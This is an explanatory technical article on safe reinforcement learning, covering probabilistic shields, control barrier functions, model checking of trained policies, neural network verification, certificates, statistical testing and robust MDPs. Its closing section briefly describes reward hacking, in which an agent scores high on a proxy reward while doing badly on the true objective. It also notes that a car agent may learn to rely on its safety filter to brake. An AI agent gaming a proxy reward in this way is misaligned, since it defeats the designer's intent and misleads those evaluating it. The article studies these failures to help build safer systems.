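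The pessimistic shield assumes the worst case on the paths not taken, and permits a risk only after the agent has made enough safe choices. It blocks the stairs behind both doors. Every policy under this shield is safe, but the shield also blocks many safe policies.

A saturated shield guarantees the threshold, and allowing any further policy would break that guarantee. One such shield allows the stairs only behind the east door, and another allows them only behind the west door. Saturated shields always exist, but no known algorithm computes one directly. Heck and colleagues work towards one in steps. They start with a shield that allows only the safest actions, then go through the choices the agent made in earlier runs. They add a choice if the worst policy that the enlarged shield allows still meets the threshold. The order matters because once the shield allows the stairs in the east,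 it can no longer allow them in the west.

The shield can also grow while the agent trains, but only between runs. If it could change during a run, a robot that entered by the east door would add the stairs there to the shield, while one that entered by the west door would add the other stairs. The robot would then fall every time.

The researchers tested the shields on a small corridor, a power-management problem and two drone deliveries, the largest with about 87,000 states. The table gives the probability of failure for an agent that ignored safety, with a threshold of 0.2. The figures in brackets are the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed. The table uses a version of the local rule that adds a fixed allowance to the lowest risk.

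| Model | No shield | Safest actions only | Local rule | Built during training | Built from logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 0.125 | 0 (2%) | 0.125 (74%) | 0.125 (94%) | 0.125 (97%) |
| Power management | 0.479 | 0 (77%) | 0.479 (100%) | 0.062 (87%) | 0.097 (91%) |
| Small drone task | 0.240 | 0 (21%) | 0.240 (100%) | 0.160 (54%) | 0.200 (66%) |
| Large drone task | 0.912 | 0 (16%) | 0.139 (92%) | 0.197 (73%) | 0.200 (74%) |

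The local rule exceeded the threshold on two of the four models. On power management, its failure probability stayed at 0.479 even with a threshold of 0.01. But on the large drone task, the rule happened to meet the threshold and allowed more actions than the shields that guarantee meeting it. The pessimistic shield was about as strict as a rule that allows only the safest actions, and the optimistic one had no advantage over the local rule. The shields built step by step needed up to about 430 megabytes of memory and handled at least 700 checks per second.

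### Letting the agent divide the risk

The impossibility result assumes that the shield must evaluate a run without information about what the agent would have done elsewhere. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, have the agent commit in advance. The agent has a risk budget, and with each action it declares a budget for every possible next state. The probability-weighted average of these budgets must not exceed the current budget, and no state may receive a budget below the lowest risk achievable from it.

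The robot outside the building starts with a budget of 0.5. It can declare a budget of 1 for the east door and 0 for the west, and may then take the stairs only if it enters by the east door. It can also declare the reverse, so the shield allows both safe policies.

Every policy that follows these rules meets the threshold from the first training run. If the program has the exact values of the lowest achievable risks, the best of these policies is as good as the best safe policy. For the two-route robot with a limit of one fall in 20 runs, this best policy is the same mixture of routes that solves the constrained MDP, but a learner solving the constrained MDP may exceed the limit during training.

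*ProSh* uses similar budgets when the program has to learn the lowest achievable costs. If the learned estimates are nearly right, the expected cost exceeds the budget only slightly.

### Shields for unknown dynamics

Saturated shields and the 2025 shield that lets the agent divide its risk require exact transition probabilities. The 2026 shield by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues needs only an interval for each probability, which a program can estimate by trying each action many times in a simulator. The shield then assumes the worst values within the intervals.

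Suppose the two-route robot falls in 10 of 100 simulated attempts at the short route. The 95 per cent interval for the risk runs from 4.9 to 17.6 per cent. To keep falls below one in 20 runs, the shield has to be set using the upper end, so it allows the short route in at most 28 per cent of runs. With 1,000 falls in 10,000 attempts, the upper end drops to 10.6 per cent and the limit rises to 47 per cent of runs. If the risk were known to be 10 per cent, the limit would be 50 per cent.

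A shield that treats the observed frequency as the true risk is less conservative and can fail. If the true risk is 10 per cent, 100 attempts have about a 6 per cent chance of producing five falls or fewer. The shield would then always allow the short route, and the robot would fall twice as often as permitted.

The method needs a simulator in which the program can try every action in every state, including the dangerous ones. The designer must also know either which transitions are possible or the smallest probability that any possible transition can have. Without this knowledge, even a million attempts without a fall would not prove that a fall is impossible. The intervals must also all hold at once, so in a model with 1,000 transitions, an overall confidence of 95 per cent requires each interval to hold with 99.995 per cent confidence.

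The researchers tested the method on two versions each of a media-streaming problem, a grid world with bombs, and Pacman, using between 10 and 20,000 samples per state and action. Shields based on observed frequencies often missed the threshold at small and moderate sample sizes. The robust shields met it, but earned less reward when samples were few. The exception was one version of Pacman, where the smallest samples left the intervals too wide for any robust shield to meet the threshold. Each evaluation used only 15 test runs, too few to confirm a threshold close to 1, so the guarantee depends on the proof.

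*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) trains a backup policy alongside the task policy to make failure as unlikely as possible. The shield allows an action if the risk of taking it and then switching to the backup is below a limit for that step. Otherwise, the backup acts. The limits add up to the total permitted risk. For example, if the permitted risk is 0.05 over a run of 100 steps, the limit for each step could be 0.0005.

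Their theorem states that the whole run then stays within the permitted risk if the backup's risk at the start is also below that limit. This condition is too weak. Suppose the first step has an unavoidable risk of 0.049, and at each later step the agent can choose between a safe action and one with a risk of 0.00049. All the theorem's conditions hold, but an agent that always takes the risky action fails in more than 9 per cent of runs. The bound is correct if the designer first subtracts the backup's risk at the start from the permitted 0.05.

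If the transition probabilities are unknown, the program can estimate them from experience. The proof then assumes that the risk of any action that is too risky becomes apparent within a fixed number of steps. It also requires a very large number of visits to each state-action pair. For 100 states, four actions, a ten-step horizon and a limit of 0.0005 per step, that number is in the hundreds of billions, ignoring the formula's constant factor. In experiments with far less data, the method mostly met its safety targets, with exceptions mainly in larger environments.

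Goodall and Belardinelli also compared their shield with the 2025 shield that lets the agent divide its risk, and gave both shields the exact probabilities. The table shows the return, with the share of safe runs in brackets.

| Task | Required share of safe runs | Backup policy | Divided risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 0.96 | −21.4 (0.951) | −26.0 (0.990) |
| Bridge crossing | 0.95 | 1.000 (1.000) | 0.933 (0.978) |
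| Coloured bombs | 0.99 | 26.3 (0.997) | 19.0 (0.985) |
| Small Pacman | 0.99 | 0.995 (0.997) | 0.966 (0.993) |

In theory, the shield with divided risk does not reduce return, but here the agent earned less with it on every task. The agent has to choose a budget for each possible next state as well as an action, which makes learning harder. The two shares below the requirement are close enough to it that sampling error could explain the gap.

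Many robots use shields that rely on neural networks and have no such proof. In *Temporal Difference Learning of Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Value Functions* (2026), a simulated one-legged robot switched to a backup policy whenever its predicted probability of success fell below 99 per cent. It succeeded more often than without the shield, but less than 99 per cent of the time, probably because it visited states unlike the training data. In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026), a filter for a robot arm reduced the share of runs with collisions from 66 to 27 per cent, with no significant change in task success.

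### Control barrier functions

A car's speed and distance from a wall vary continuously, so a program cannot list all the states. Control engineers often use a control barrier function instead. This is a function h of the state that is zero or positive in the safe set and negative outside it. From every safe state, some available control must satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −κh,

where κ is a positive constant. (The general definition allows other increasing functions of h on the right.) The condition lets h shrink, but only more and more slowly as it approaches zero. If h starts positive and the controller always satisfies the condition, h never becomes negative.

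For the car that can brake at 8 metres per second squared, a suitable function is the distance left over after a full stop,

h = d − v²/16,

where d is the distance to the wall and v is the speed. If u is the acceleration, d changes at the rate −v and v at the rate u, so dh/dt = −v − vu/8. Putting this into the condition and solving for u gives

u ≤ 8κh/v − 8.

The filter passes on the agent's action if it satisfies this limit and otherwise replaces it with the nearest acceleration that does, which is called projection. The table shows what the filter does at 20 metres per second, with κ = 1, if the agent chooses an acceleration of 2.

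| Distance to the wall (m) | h (m) | Highest acceleration allowed | Acceleration applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 40 | 8 | 2 |
| 45 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 35 | 10 | −4 | −4 |
| 25 | 0 | −8 | −8 |

At 25 metres, the car needs all the remaining distance to stop, and the filter brakes as hard as it can. With a smaller κ, the filter intervenes earlier. At κ = 0.5, it would already be braking at 4 metres per second squared at a distance of 45 metres. The required braking never exceeds what the brakes can deliver, because h includes the braking distance. On a wet road where braking may drop to 6 metres per second squared, the designer would have to use h = d − v²/12, and the car would need 33 metres to stop.

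With several controls, such as steering and braking, the program finds the nearest permitted combination by solving a small optimisation problem at each step. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints* (Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray, 2026) does this for tasks with deadlines. Suppose a drone must reach a moving charger within 60 seconds. The drone's top speed is 5 metres per second, and the wind can push it at up to 1 metre per second. The charger is 100 metres away and can move at up to 1 metre per second. In the worst case, the charger moves 60 metres further away and the drone has to cover 160 metres at 4 metres per second, which takes 40 seconds. The barrier function is the slack before the deadline, which here is 20 seconds.

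The learner can explore freely while there is plenty of slack, but the filter steers the drone to the charger as the slack runs out. A filter can therefore make an idle agent move if the task has a deadline. The method works with any learning algorithm, but the designer has to know limits on the wind and the charger's speed. Yüksel and colleagues also assume that the drone can change its velocity instantly. For heavier vehicles, the designer would have to calculate more carefully what they can reach in time.

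### What a shield costs

Building the model is usually the hardest part. Pranger and Könighofer say that it takes considerable expertise to write a model in a model checker's language and to leave out details that do not affect safety. With TempestPy, the user supplies the model, a safety property and a threshold. The program computes the risk of every action once, before training, and then masks or replaces actions in standard learning software. A companion library, MiniGridSafe, writes the model automatically for grid worlds. TempestPy currently has to list every state to compute the risks, so it only works on small problems.

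They tested the library on a grid where the agent could slip into lava. With thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 per action, shielded agents learned quickly and fell in only a few times, while unshielded agents kept falling in throughout training. In another grid, the agent had to reach a goal without being caught by an opponent patrolling a fixed route. The shield assumed the worst possible opponent and used a threshold of 0, so checking single actions was enough.

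A shield can also reduce the return. Ruling out every fall lowers the two-route robot's return by a tenth, because it has to take the safe route. Even a restriction used only in training may prevent the agent from discovering the best policy to use afterwards. Chen (2023), in *Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation*, considers a robot whose faulty motor may fail if it turns right twice in a row. A rule against two right turns in a row still lets the robot eventually try every action in every state, so it can learn the best unrestricted policy. If the rule instead permits a right move only after two moves up, the robot can never try moving right from the bottom two rows of a grid, so it may miss that policy. Chen gives an exact test for whether a rule preserves the best policy, but only for known environments without randomness.

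*Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that a replacement shield preserves safety but may degrade performance. For example, a robot trained without a shield prefers the shorter of two routes. If a shield added after training replaces the first step of that route with standing still, the robot proposes the same step again and never leaves the fork.

Training with the shield avoids this, but the policy may then depend on the shield. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), robots learn to choose actions that their filter will not override, and the researchers keep the same filter at deployment. An agent that receives the replacement action's reward has no reason to avoid overrides, so a car trained this way may drive at a wall at full speed and rely on the filter to brake.

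## Verifying the trained policy

Guarantees from reward design apply to the optimal policy, but training may produce a different one. Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026) point out in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* that rewards derived from temporal formulas have the same limitation, except possibly in finite systems. The designer therefore has to check the trained policy unless a shield blocks unsafe actions at run time. One way is to compare the policy's return with a threshold such as σ, but few rewards come with such a threshold.

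### Turning the policy into a Markov chain

If the system has finitely many states and the designer knows the transition probabilities, a program can calculate the exact probability of failure. Fixing the policy π removes all choices from the MDP and leaves a Markov chain, in which every state leads to the next ones with fixed probabilities. Let p(s) be the probability of ever failing from state s. Then

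p(s) = Σ P(s′ | s, π(s))·p(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′, and p is 1 in failure states and 0 in states from which the run can no longer fail. This gives one linear equation per state. Suppose that on the second move of the short route, the two-route robot falls with probability 0.1 and slides back to the fork with probability 0.2. If the trained network always takes the short route, then p = 0.1 + 0.2p at the fork, so p is 0.125.

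Programs that do this for large systems are called probabilistic model checkers. They can also analyse the whole MDP without fixing a policy, but this only gives the lowest and highest failure probabilities that any policy could have, which are 0 and 0.125 for the robot. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) notes that such bounds do not reflect how the trained policy performs. The paper also compares its method with a simpler one that follows only the network's most likely action in each state. If the robot takes the safe route nine times in ten and the short route otherwise, the simpler method gives a failure probability of 0, while the true figure is about 1 per cent.

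The chain only has to include the states that the policy can reach. The tool COOL-MC starts from the initial state, runs the network to get its action, adds every possible next state and repeats. *COOL-MC* (2022) reports a collision-avoidance benchmark with about 1.08 million states and 119 million transitions. Fixing the policy left about a million states but only 29 million transitions, which the model checker could handle. Building the chain took far longer than checking it.

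### Three bridges and a budget

In *COOL-MC*, a later paper on the same tool, Gross (2026) checked a policy for maintaining three bridges over 20 years. Each bridge has a condition from 0 (failed) to 9 (excellent) and starts at 7, 8 or 9. Without maintenance, the condition may drop by one level a year, and a drop becomes more likely as the bridge deteriorates. Every year the agent chooses, for each bridge, to do nothing (at a cost of 0), carry out minor maintenance (1) or major maintenance (2), or replace the bridge (4). The budget for every four years is 10. The run ends when a bridge fails or the 20 years are over. The reward is 1 − cost/12 for each year that does not end the run, and 0 for the year that does.

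Gross trained a neural network with PPO for 10,000 runs. The full MDP has 156,579 states and about 51 million transitions, while the chain for the trained policy has 27,856 states and 227,468 transitions. Building and checking the chain took 51 seconds on an ordinary processor. The probability that some bridge fails within the 20 years is 3.55 per cent. Some bridge reaches a critical condition with probability 11.9 per cent and a poor one with probability 36 per cent. The probability that the agent runs out of money is about one in a million.

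Gross concludes that the trained policy is suboptimal because an analysis of the full MDP showed that some policy avoids failure altogether. But the safest policy does not necessarily have the highest return. The reward for the final year is 0 whether or not a bridge fails, so the agent has no incentive to prevent a failure that year. This seems to matter, because when Gross gave the network a false date that made it always act as it would in the last four years, the failure probability rose to 7.5 per cent. Some of the 3.55 per cent may therefore come from the reward rather than from imperfect training.

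Gross also replaced the exact condition of the first bridge with one of three levels, and the failure probability hardly changed, so a rough inspection of that bridge would be enough for this policy. A designer can test many such changes without retraining the agent, because each only requires building and checking another chain.

The figures are exact for the model, but they do not describe real bridges because Gross constructed many of the model's transition probabilities artificially. A policy can also do well in a model for the wrong reasons. In *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) trained a policy on a model built from about 17,000 patient records. The policy achieved the highest survival probability possible in that model, yet it relied mostly on the doses already given instead of the patient's changing condition. Gross warns that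 such a rule may not carry over to other patients.

### Bounding what a network can do

For a car or a drone, whose states a program cannot list one by one, it can take a whole region of states and calculate bounds on the network's output over that region. Suppose a small network turns a warning signal x between 0 and 2 into a braking force

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1),

where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The designer wants to prove that y is never negative, since that would mean accelerating. The first term lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so y lies between −1 and 2. This does not settle the question. The bound is too loose because it combines the smallest first term with the largest second term, although no single x produces both.

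Splitting the region at x = 1 lets the verifier prove the property. For x between 0 and 1, the second term is 0 and y lies between 0 and 1. For x between 1 and 2, the first term is at least 1 and the second is at most 1, so y is at least 0. In a method called branch and bound, verifiers repeat such splits until they find a proof or a counterexample.

The number of splits can grow exponentially, and Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, note that the exact problem is NP-hard. They formally define a policy as violating a requirement only if all the computed outputs are unsafe, but this would miss a policy that is unsafe in part of the region. A proof of safety requires every computed output to be safe.

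In a comparison of verification tools, many performed similarly on networks for ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system that has become a standard benchmark. On other reinforcement learning policies, tools that propagate bounds scaled better than exact solvers. Mapping all unsafe inputs is harder than looking for one. For a related collision-avoidance network, an exact method took 6,352 seconds to map the unsafe region, while an approximate method found 91 per cent of it in 13 seconds.

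These benchmarks test single decisions. Proving that a network never advises a climb in a certain situation does not prove that two aircraft stay apart, because their separation also depends on how they move and on every later decision. To prove that they stay apart, the program has to propagate the bounds through the aircraft dynamics as well as the network.

Suppose a car is 30 to 31 metres from a wall at 20 metres per second, and the network sets the brakes once a second. The verifier finds that the network brakes at 7 to 8 metres per second squared throughout this region. After one second, the car is 13.5 to 15 metres from the wall, moving at 12 to 13 metres per second. If the same bounds on braking hold throughout this new region, then after another second the car is 4 to 7 metres away, moving at 4 to 6 metres per second. If the bounds hold there too, the car stops within another 6²/(2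 × 7) = 2.6 metres, which is at least 1.4 metres short of the wall from every state in the original region.

The range of distances grew from 1 metre to 3 in two seconds, and some of this growth may be an artefact of the method. Suppose the true set of states is a square that rotates by 45 degrees at each step. If the program encloses the rotated square in an upright box and uses that box as the start of the next step, the sides grow by a factor of 1.41 per step and are 32 times too long after ten steps. Newer tools use more flexible shapes or polynomials to limit this effect. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) finds that researchers have mostly demonstrated such methods on small simulated systems, such as quadrotors and simplified cars, with accurate models and no randomness.

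### Certificates for all time

Following the system step by step gets harder as the run gets longer. A certificate is a function of the state whose value changes in a way that proves the requirement holds for all time, so the verifier only has to check the change over a single step or instant, however long the run is.

To prove that a system settles at a target state, control engineers use a Lyapunov function V. It is 0 at the target and positive everywhere else, and at every other state in the region it must satisfy

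∇V(x)·f(x) < 0,

where f(x) is the rate at which the state changes under the trained policy. The left side is the rate of change of V, so V always decreases. The system must also be unable to leave the region.

For example, suppose that under the trained policy an error x changes at the rate −x + x³. With V = x², the rate of change of V is −2x²(1 − x²), which is negative for any nonzero x between −1 and 1. So any error smaller than 1 in magnitude shrinks toward zero. At x = 1.5, V increases, so an error that starts there grows.

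A barrier function, as used in shields, can also prove that a trained policy is safe, if the network's own action satisfies dh/dt ≥ −κh in every safe state.

Systems with randomness need a supermartingale, which is a quantity that does not increase on average. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, use one to prove that a system probably reaches a target without entering an unsafe state. Their function V must meet four conditions:

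- V is never negative.
- V is at most 1 in every starting state.
- V is at least λ in every unsafe state, where λ is greater than 1.
- Until the run reaches the target or an unsafe state, each step lowers the expected value of V by at least some fixed ε > 0.

Since V cannot fall below 0, the run must eventually reach the target or an unsafe state. The expected value starts at no more than 1 and never rises, and an unsafe state contributes at least λ, so the probability of failure is at most 1/λ. For the original short route, where the robot falls with probability 0.1, let V be 1 at the fork, 0.95 after the first move, 0 at the goal and 9 after a fall. The expected value after the second move is 0.1 × 9 = 0.9, so V meets the conditions with λ = 9 and ε = 0.05. The probability of a fall is therefore at most 1/9, or about 11 per cent. Žikelić and colleagues also prove a tighter bound, and combine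 the certificates for several sub-tasks into a guarantee for a longer task.

Reinforcement learning may supply some certificates with little extra work. Suppose a robot has to reach its charger and stay there, and earns a reward of 1 for every step at the charger. With a discount factor of 0.9, the value is 10 at the charger, 9 one move away and 8.1 two moves away. Subtracting these from 10 gives 0, 1 and 1.9, which decrease as the robot approaches the charger, as a certificate should. Abate and colleagues prove that a suitable reward makes this work for any LTL formula that the policy satisfies with probability 1, provided that the expected time to reach rewarded states is bounded where the certificate must strictly decrease. They confirmed it on a small grid with exactly computed values. A learned value function would contain errors, so the designer would have to check that the certificate's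 conditions hold. A bad policy would still fail this check, but the errors could make a good policy fail too.

### A learner and a verifier

Researchers can't write a certificate by hand for most neural policies, so they train a second network to represent one. The learner adjusts this network, and often the policy too, until the conditions hold at a set of sample states. A verifier then searches the whole region for a state where they fail. Any counterexample goes into the training data, and the process repeats. In the example with x², a verifier checking errors up to 2 might return x = 1.5, and the learner would have to change the policy or accept a smaller region.

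Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, found that this loop needs a good starting point. In the task of balancing a pole on a cart, it never succeeded from scratch. Their method first uses simulated runs to train a policy that nearly works and roughly estimate the states from which it succeeds. After this stage alone, all the sampled runs converged, but the verifier could not prove convergence. With both stages, the proof succeeded in all five attempts.

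The table shows how far they got with systems of different sizes.

| System | Variables | What they established | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum and three others | 2 | Proof that every run from the region gets close to the target | 3 to 4 seconds |
| Cart and pole | 4 | The same | 21 hours |
| Quadrotor moving in a plane | 6 | Proof that the state never leaves a certain region | 58 hours |
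| Quadrotor in three dimensions | 12 | No proof, but over a million simulated runs converged | – |

In the largest system, a longer search often still found states that violated the Lyapunov condition, even though every sampled run converged.

Work from 2026 has not removed this limit. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) covers continuous-time systems with random disturbances, but in practice only up to about five variables. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) calls verification the main challenge and uses bounds on higher derivatives to reduce the number of splits the verifier needs. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (November 2026) uses networks that are positive away from the target by construction, so there are fewer conditions to check, but it leaves higher-dimensional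 systems to future work.

### Rewards from a verified model

A designer can also verify a model before training and derive the reward from it. Qian and Mitsch (2023), in *Reward Shaping from Hybrid Systems Models in Reinforcement Learning*, did this with a model of a train protection system. It is a hybrid system, which means that it combines discrete decisions, such as when to brake, with continuous motion. In the model, a train must brake fully if its distance to the next speed limit is at most

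(v² − d²)/(2B) + (A/B + 1)(Aε²/2 + vε),

where v is its speed, d the next limit, A and B the strongest acceleration and braking, and ε the time between decisions. The first term is the braking distance, and the second allows for the train accelerating until its next decision. At 80 km/h, with a limit of 40 km/h ahead, A = B = 3 metres per second squared and ε = 0.1 seconds, the distance is 66 metres.

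The ModelPlex tool turns the verified model into a formula that a program can check for each action. Qian and Mitsch replace the formula's yes-or-no result with a number that measures how far the action is from the boundary between satisfying and violating the formula. If a train is 10 metres too close and brakes at 1 metre per second squared instead of 3, the number is −2, because braking harder by 2 would satisfy the formula. In their experiments, the agent lost the size of this number plus 1 whenever it violated the formula, and otherwise received only the reward for driving well.

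Qian and Mitsch trained agents to drive a simulated vehicle through stretches with limits of 50, 80, 40 and 50 km/h. With the new reward, training levelled off after 1,250 rounds, compared with 3,000 for a reward written by hand, even though the learning rate was ten times lower. But the proof did not carry over to the trained agents. Some stayed below the limits, while others were still driving too fast when a lower limit began. The reward for driving fast can outweigh the penalty, because nothing in the method ensures that the penalty is large enough. They suggest increasing the penalty or adding a shield.

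In a second experiment, they deliberately changed the formula so that the vehicle had to meet each speed limit only by the end of its stretch. When they also gave speed more weight, the agent sped up towards the end of the 80 km/h stretch and entered the next one too fast. The model clearly influenced the agent's behaviour, so a mistake in a model would probably influence it too.

### What 3,000 clean runs prove

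Testing requires only a simulator or the real machine. Belzner and Wirsing (2021), in *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints*, calculate how much confidence a set of test runs justifies. They start by treating every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally plausible, and update this after each run. After n runs without a failure, the confidence that the failure probability is below q is

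1 − (1 − q)ⁿ⁺¹.

If none of 3,000 runs fails, the designer can be 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰¹, or 95 per cent, confident that the failure probability is below q = 0.001. If one run fails, the same confidence takes about 4,740 runs. Each tenfold reduction in q takes ten times as many runs.

Tests find common failures quickly. The bridge policy fails in 3.55 per cent of runs, so 83 runs would have a 95 per cent chance of including a failure. The policy also has a one-in-a-million risk of running out of money, and it would take about 2.6 million runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing that happen. The model checker calculated this risk in under a minute.

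The designer also has to count the policies that did not pass. Suppose she trains 20 networks, each of which fails on average once in 1,000 runs, and tests each one 3,000 times. There is a 64 per cent chance that at least one network never fails in testing, even though it is no safer than the others.

The calculation also requires the runs to be independent and their conditions to match those the agent will face. If all 3,000 runs took place on a dry floor, they provide no upper bound on how often the robot will fall on a wet one.

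## Testing the assumptions behind a guarantee

A proof about an agent's behaviour applies to the real system only if its assumptions are true there. A reviewer who finds no mistake in the proof still has to check whether training reached an optimal policy, whether the model matches the real system, whether the agent can observe what the specification depends on, and whether the specification captures what the designer wanted.

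### Did training reach the optimum?

With a penalty of 1 for a fall, the two-route robot's safe route scores only 0.009 higher than the short one. A reviewer who knows only that the trained policy scores within 0.01 of the best can't rule out that the robot takes the short route every time and falls in one run out of ten.

A penalty of 10 lowers the short route's value to −0.09 and widens the other route's lead to 0.819. A robot that takes the short route with probability x loses 0.819x relative to the best policy, so a policy within 0.01 of the best must have x ≤ 0.0122. It falls with probability at most 0.1 × 0.0122, or about 0.0012.

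By the same calculation, a penalty of 1,000 would limit falls to about one run in 90,000. But this assumes that the learner stays within 0.01 of the best, and a neural network's errors tend to grow with the size of the numbers it has to predict. If the shortfall is instead 1 per cent of the difference between the best and the worst possible run, the limit on falls is 1.2 per cent with a penalty of 10, and no penalty brings it below 1 per cent. Large penalties can also stop an agent from exploring, as some earlier experiments showed.

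Training may have stopped short of the optimum if the return was still rising or if runs with different random seeds produced different policies. The clearest sign is a simple hand-written policy that earns more than the trained one, since the reviewer can check this without knowing the optimum. If none of these signs appear but the lead is small, it is safer to verify the trained policy directly.

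### Is the model right?

Suppose the robot trains in a simulator where the risk of falling is 9 per cent, but the risk on the real floor is 10 per cent. With a penalty of 1, the short route is worth 0.738 in the simulator, more than the safe route, so the robot learns to take it even though the safe route is better on the real floor. With a penalty of 10, the robot would make the same mistake only if the simulated risk were below 1.7 per cent. Making the safe route better by a wide margin therefore also protects against errors in the model.

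Small errors accumulate in longer tasks, and Lobel and Parr (2024) work out how fast in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*. Suppose the model assigns 1 per cent of the probability to the wrong next states at each step. After one step, the predicted and true distributions over states overlap by at least 99 per cent. Each further step preserves at least 99 per cent of the remaining overlap, so at least 90 per cent remains after ten steps, but perhaps only 37 per cent after 100.

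If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the model misplaces a share δ of the probability at each step, its estimate of a policy's value is wrong by at most

1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − δ)).

With a discount factor of 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the bound is about 50, when the highest possible value is 100. The older bound gave 99 because it let the misplaced probability keep adding up, even past 1. No smaller bound is possible in general, because the error is exactly this large when the real agent earns 1 per step forever but the model gives it a 1 per cent chance per step of moving permanently to a state with no reward. A policy that is optimal in the model falls short of the true optimum by at most twice the bound, which is about 100 here and so guarantees almost nothing.

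A reviewer may mainly want to know whether the model ranks policies correctly. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a model as exploitable if some policy is better than another in the model but worse in reality. It proves that nearly every imperfect model is exploitable, even when only near-optimal policies are compared. The exceptions are models that rank all policies correctly and cases where all policies are equally good, either in the model or in reality.

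The paper also shows when such reversals must be small. If a reversal exceeds ε in both the model and reality, the model's value for at least one of the two policies must be wrong by more than ε. Lobel and Parr's bound rules this out when the model is accurate enough. For ε = 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the model can assign up to 1.2 per cent of the probability at each step to the wrong next states. For a discount factor of 0.99, the limit is 0.01 per cent. Planning ten times as far ahead therefore requires a model about 120 times as accurate.

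Training can also lead an agent to the places where the model is wrong. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse delivery robot that has mostly driven along the main corridor. It finds a shortcut that looks safe in its model because the model contains no data on the forklifts that drive there. A reviewer should be suspicious if a policy spends much of its time where there is little data, or earns less reward in reality than the model predicted.

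### What robust methods add

A robust MDP replaces the single model with a set of possible models, and the agent maximises its return in the worst of them. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a game in which the agent picks actions and an opponent, "nature", picks the transition probabilities from the set. If the penalty for a fall is 1 and the risk on the short route is between 0.05 and 0.15, the short route is worth between 0.63 and 0.81. The robust choice is therefore the safe route, which is worth 0.729. If the real risk is 0.05, the agent gives up 0.081 of return by choosing the safe route, but the designer has a value that holds for every model in the set. The robust shields described earlier use the same idea.

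Robust MDPs are easiest to solve if nature can choose the worst probabilities separately for each state and action, but this can make the agent too cautious. Suppose a robot has to cross two bridges, one dangerous in a west wind and the other in an east wind. Only one bridge is dangerous on any trip, but if nature chooses separately for each bridge, the robot has to plan for both being dangerous. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) notes that linking the choices makes the result less conservative and the problem harder to solve.

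Grand-Clément (2026) shows in his lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that, for general uncertainty sets, even calculating the worst-case return of one fixed policy is NP-hard. The best policy may also need memory. In one of his examples, an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions without knowing which one leads to a reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best policy without memory chooses at random every time and is worth 2.37. An agent that chooses at random once and then repeats the action that worked gets 4.29.

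A robust guarantee also requires the real system to be in the set of models. If the set is built from data and contains the true system with 95 per cent confidence, the guarantee holds with the same confidence. But if the safe route is dry in every model in the set, the robot's worst-case value does not account for a leaking pipe.

### Can the agent observe what the specification depends on?

Suppose the robot must not take the short route when the floor is wet, but it has no sensor for water. It can meet this requirement only by never taking the short route. A proof that assumes the robot can tell when the floor is wet does not apply to this robot. Likewise, a proof that assumes the robot can observe the state of its reward machine or shield does not apply if the robot cannot.

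Sensors can also be inaccurate. The car in the braking example needs 25 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. If its measured speed may be 1 metre per second too low and its measured distance 1 metre too high, it has to start braking at a measured distance of 28.6 metres. A barrier function that treats the readings as exact would let the car hit the wall.

Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, bound the return an agent can lose if an adversary shifts its sensor readings within fixed limits. The loss is at most

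2R/(1 − γ)² × D,

where R is the largest reward or penalty per step and D is the average change in the policy's action probabilities. If R is 1 and γ is 0.99, the factor in front of D is 20,000. No agent can lose more than 200 in this setting, so the bound is informative only if the shift changes the action probabilities by less than 1 per cent on average. It also limits lost return, not failures, so a safety requirement needs a separate check.

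To find information missing from the agent's observations, a reviewer can look for runs in which the agent had the same observation and took the same action, but failed in only some of them. The difference may be due to chance, but if a logged variable explains it, the agent probably needs to observe that variable.

### Is the specification what the designer meant?

The reward in a program is usually a proxy, a measurable substitute for what the designer wants. In reward hacking, an agent gets a high proxy reward but does badly on the true objective, as the circling bicycle did. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask when this is impossible. They call a proxy unhackable if no policy scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward.

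In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable among policies that either clean a room or do not. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning just the attic then scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more to the owner.

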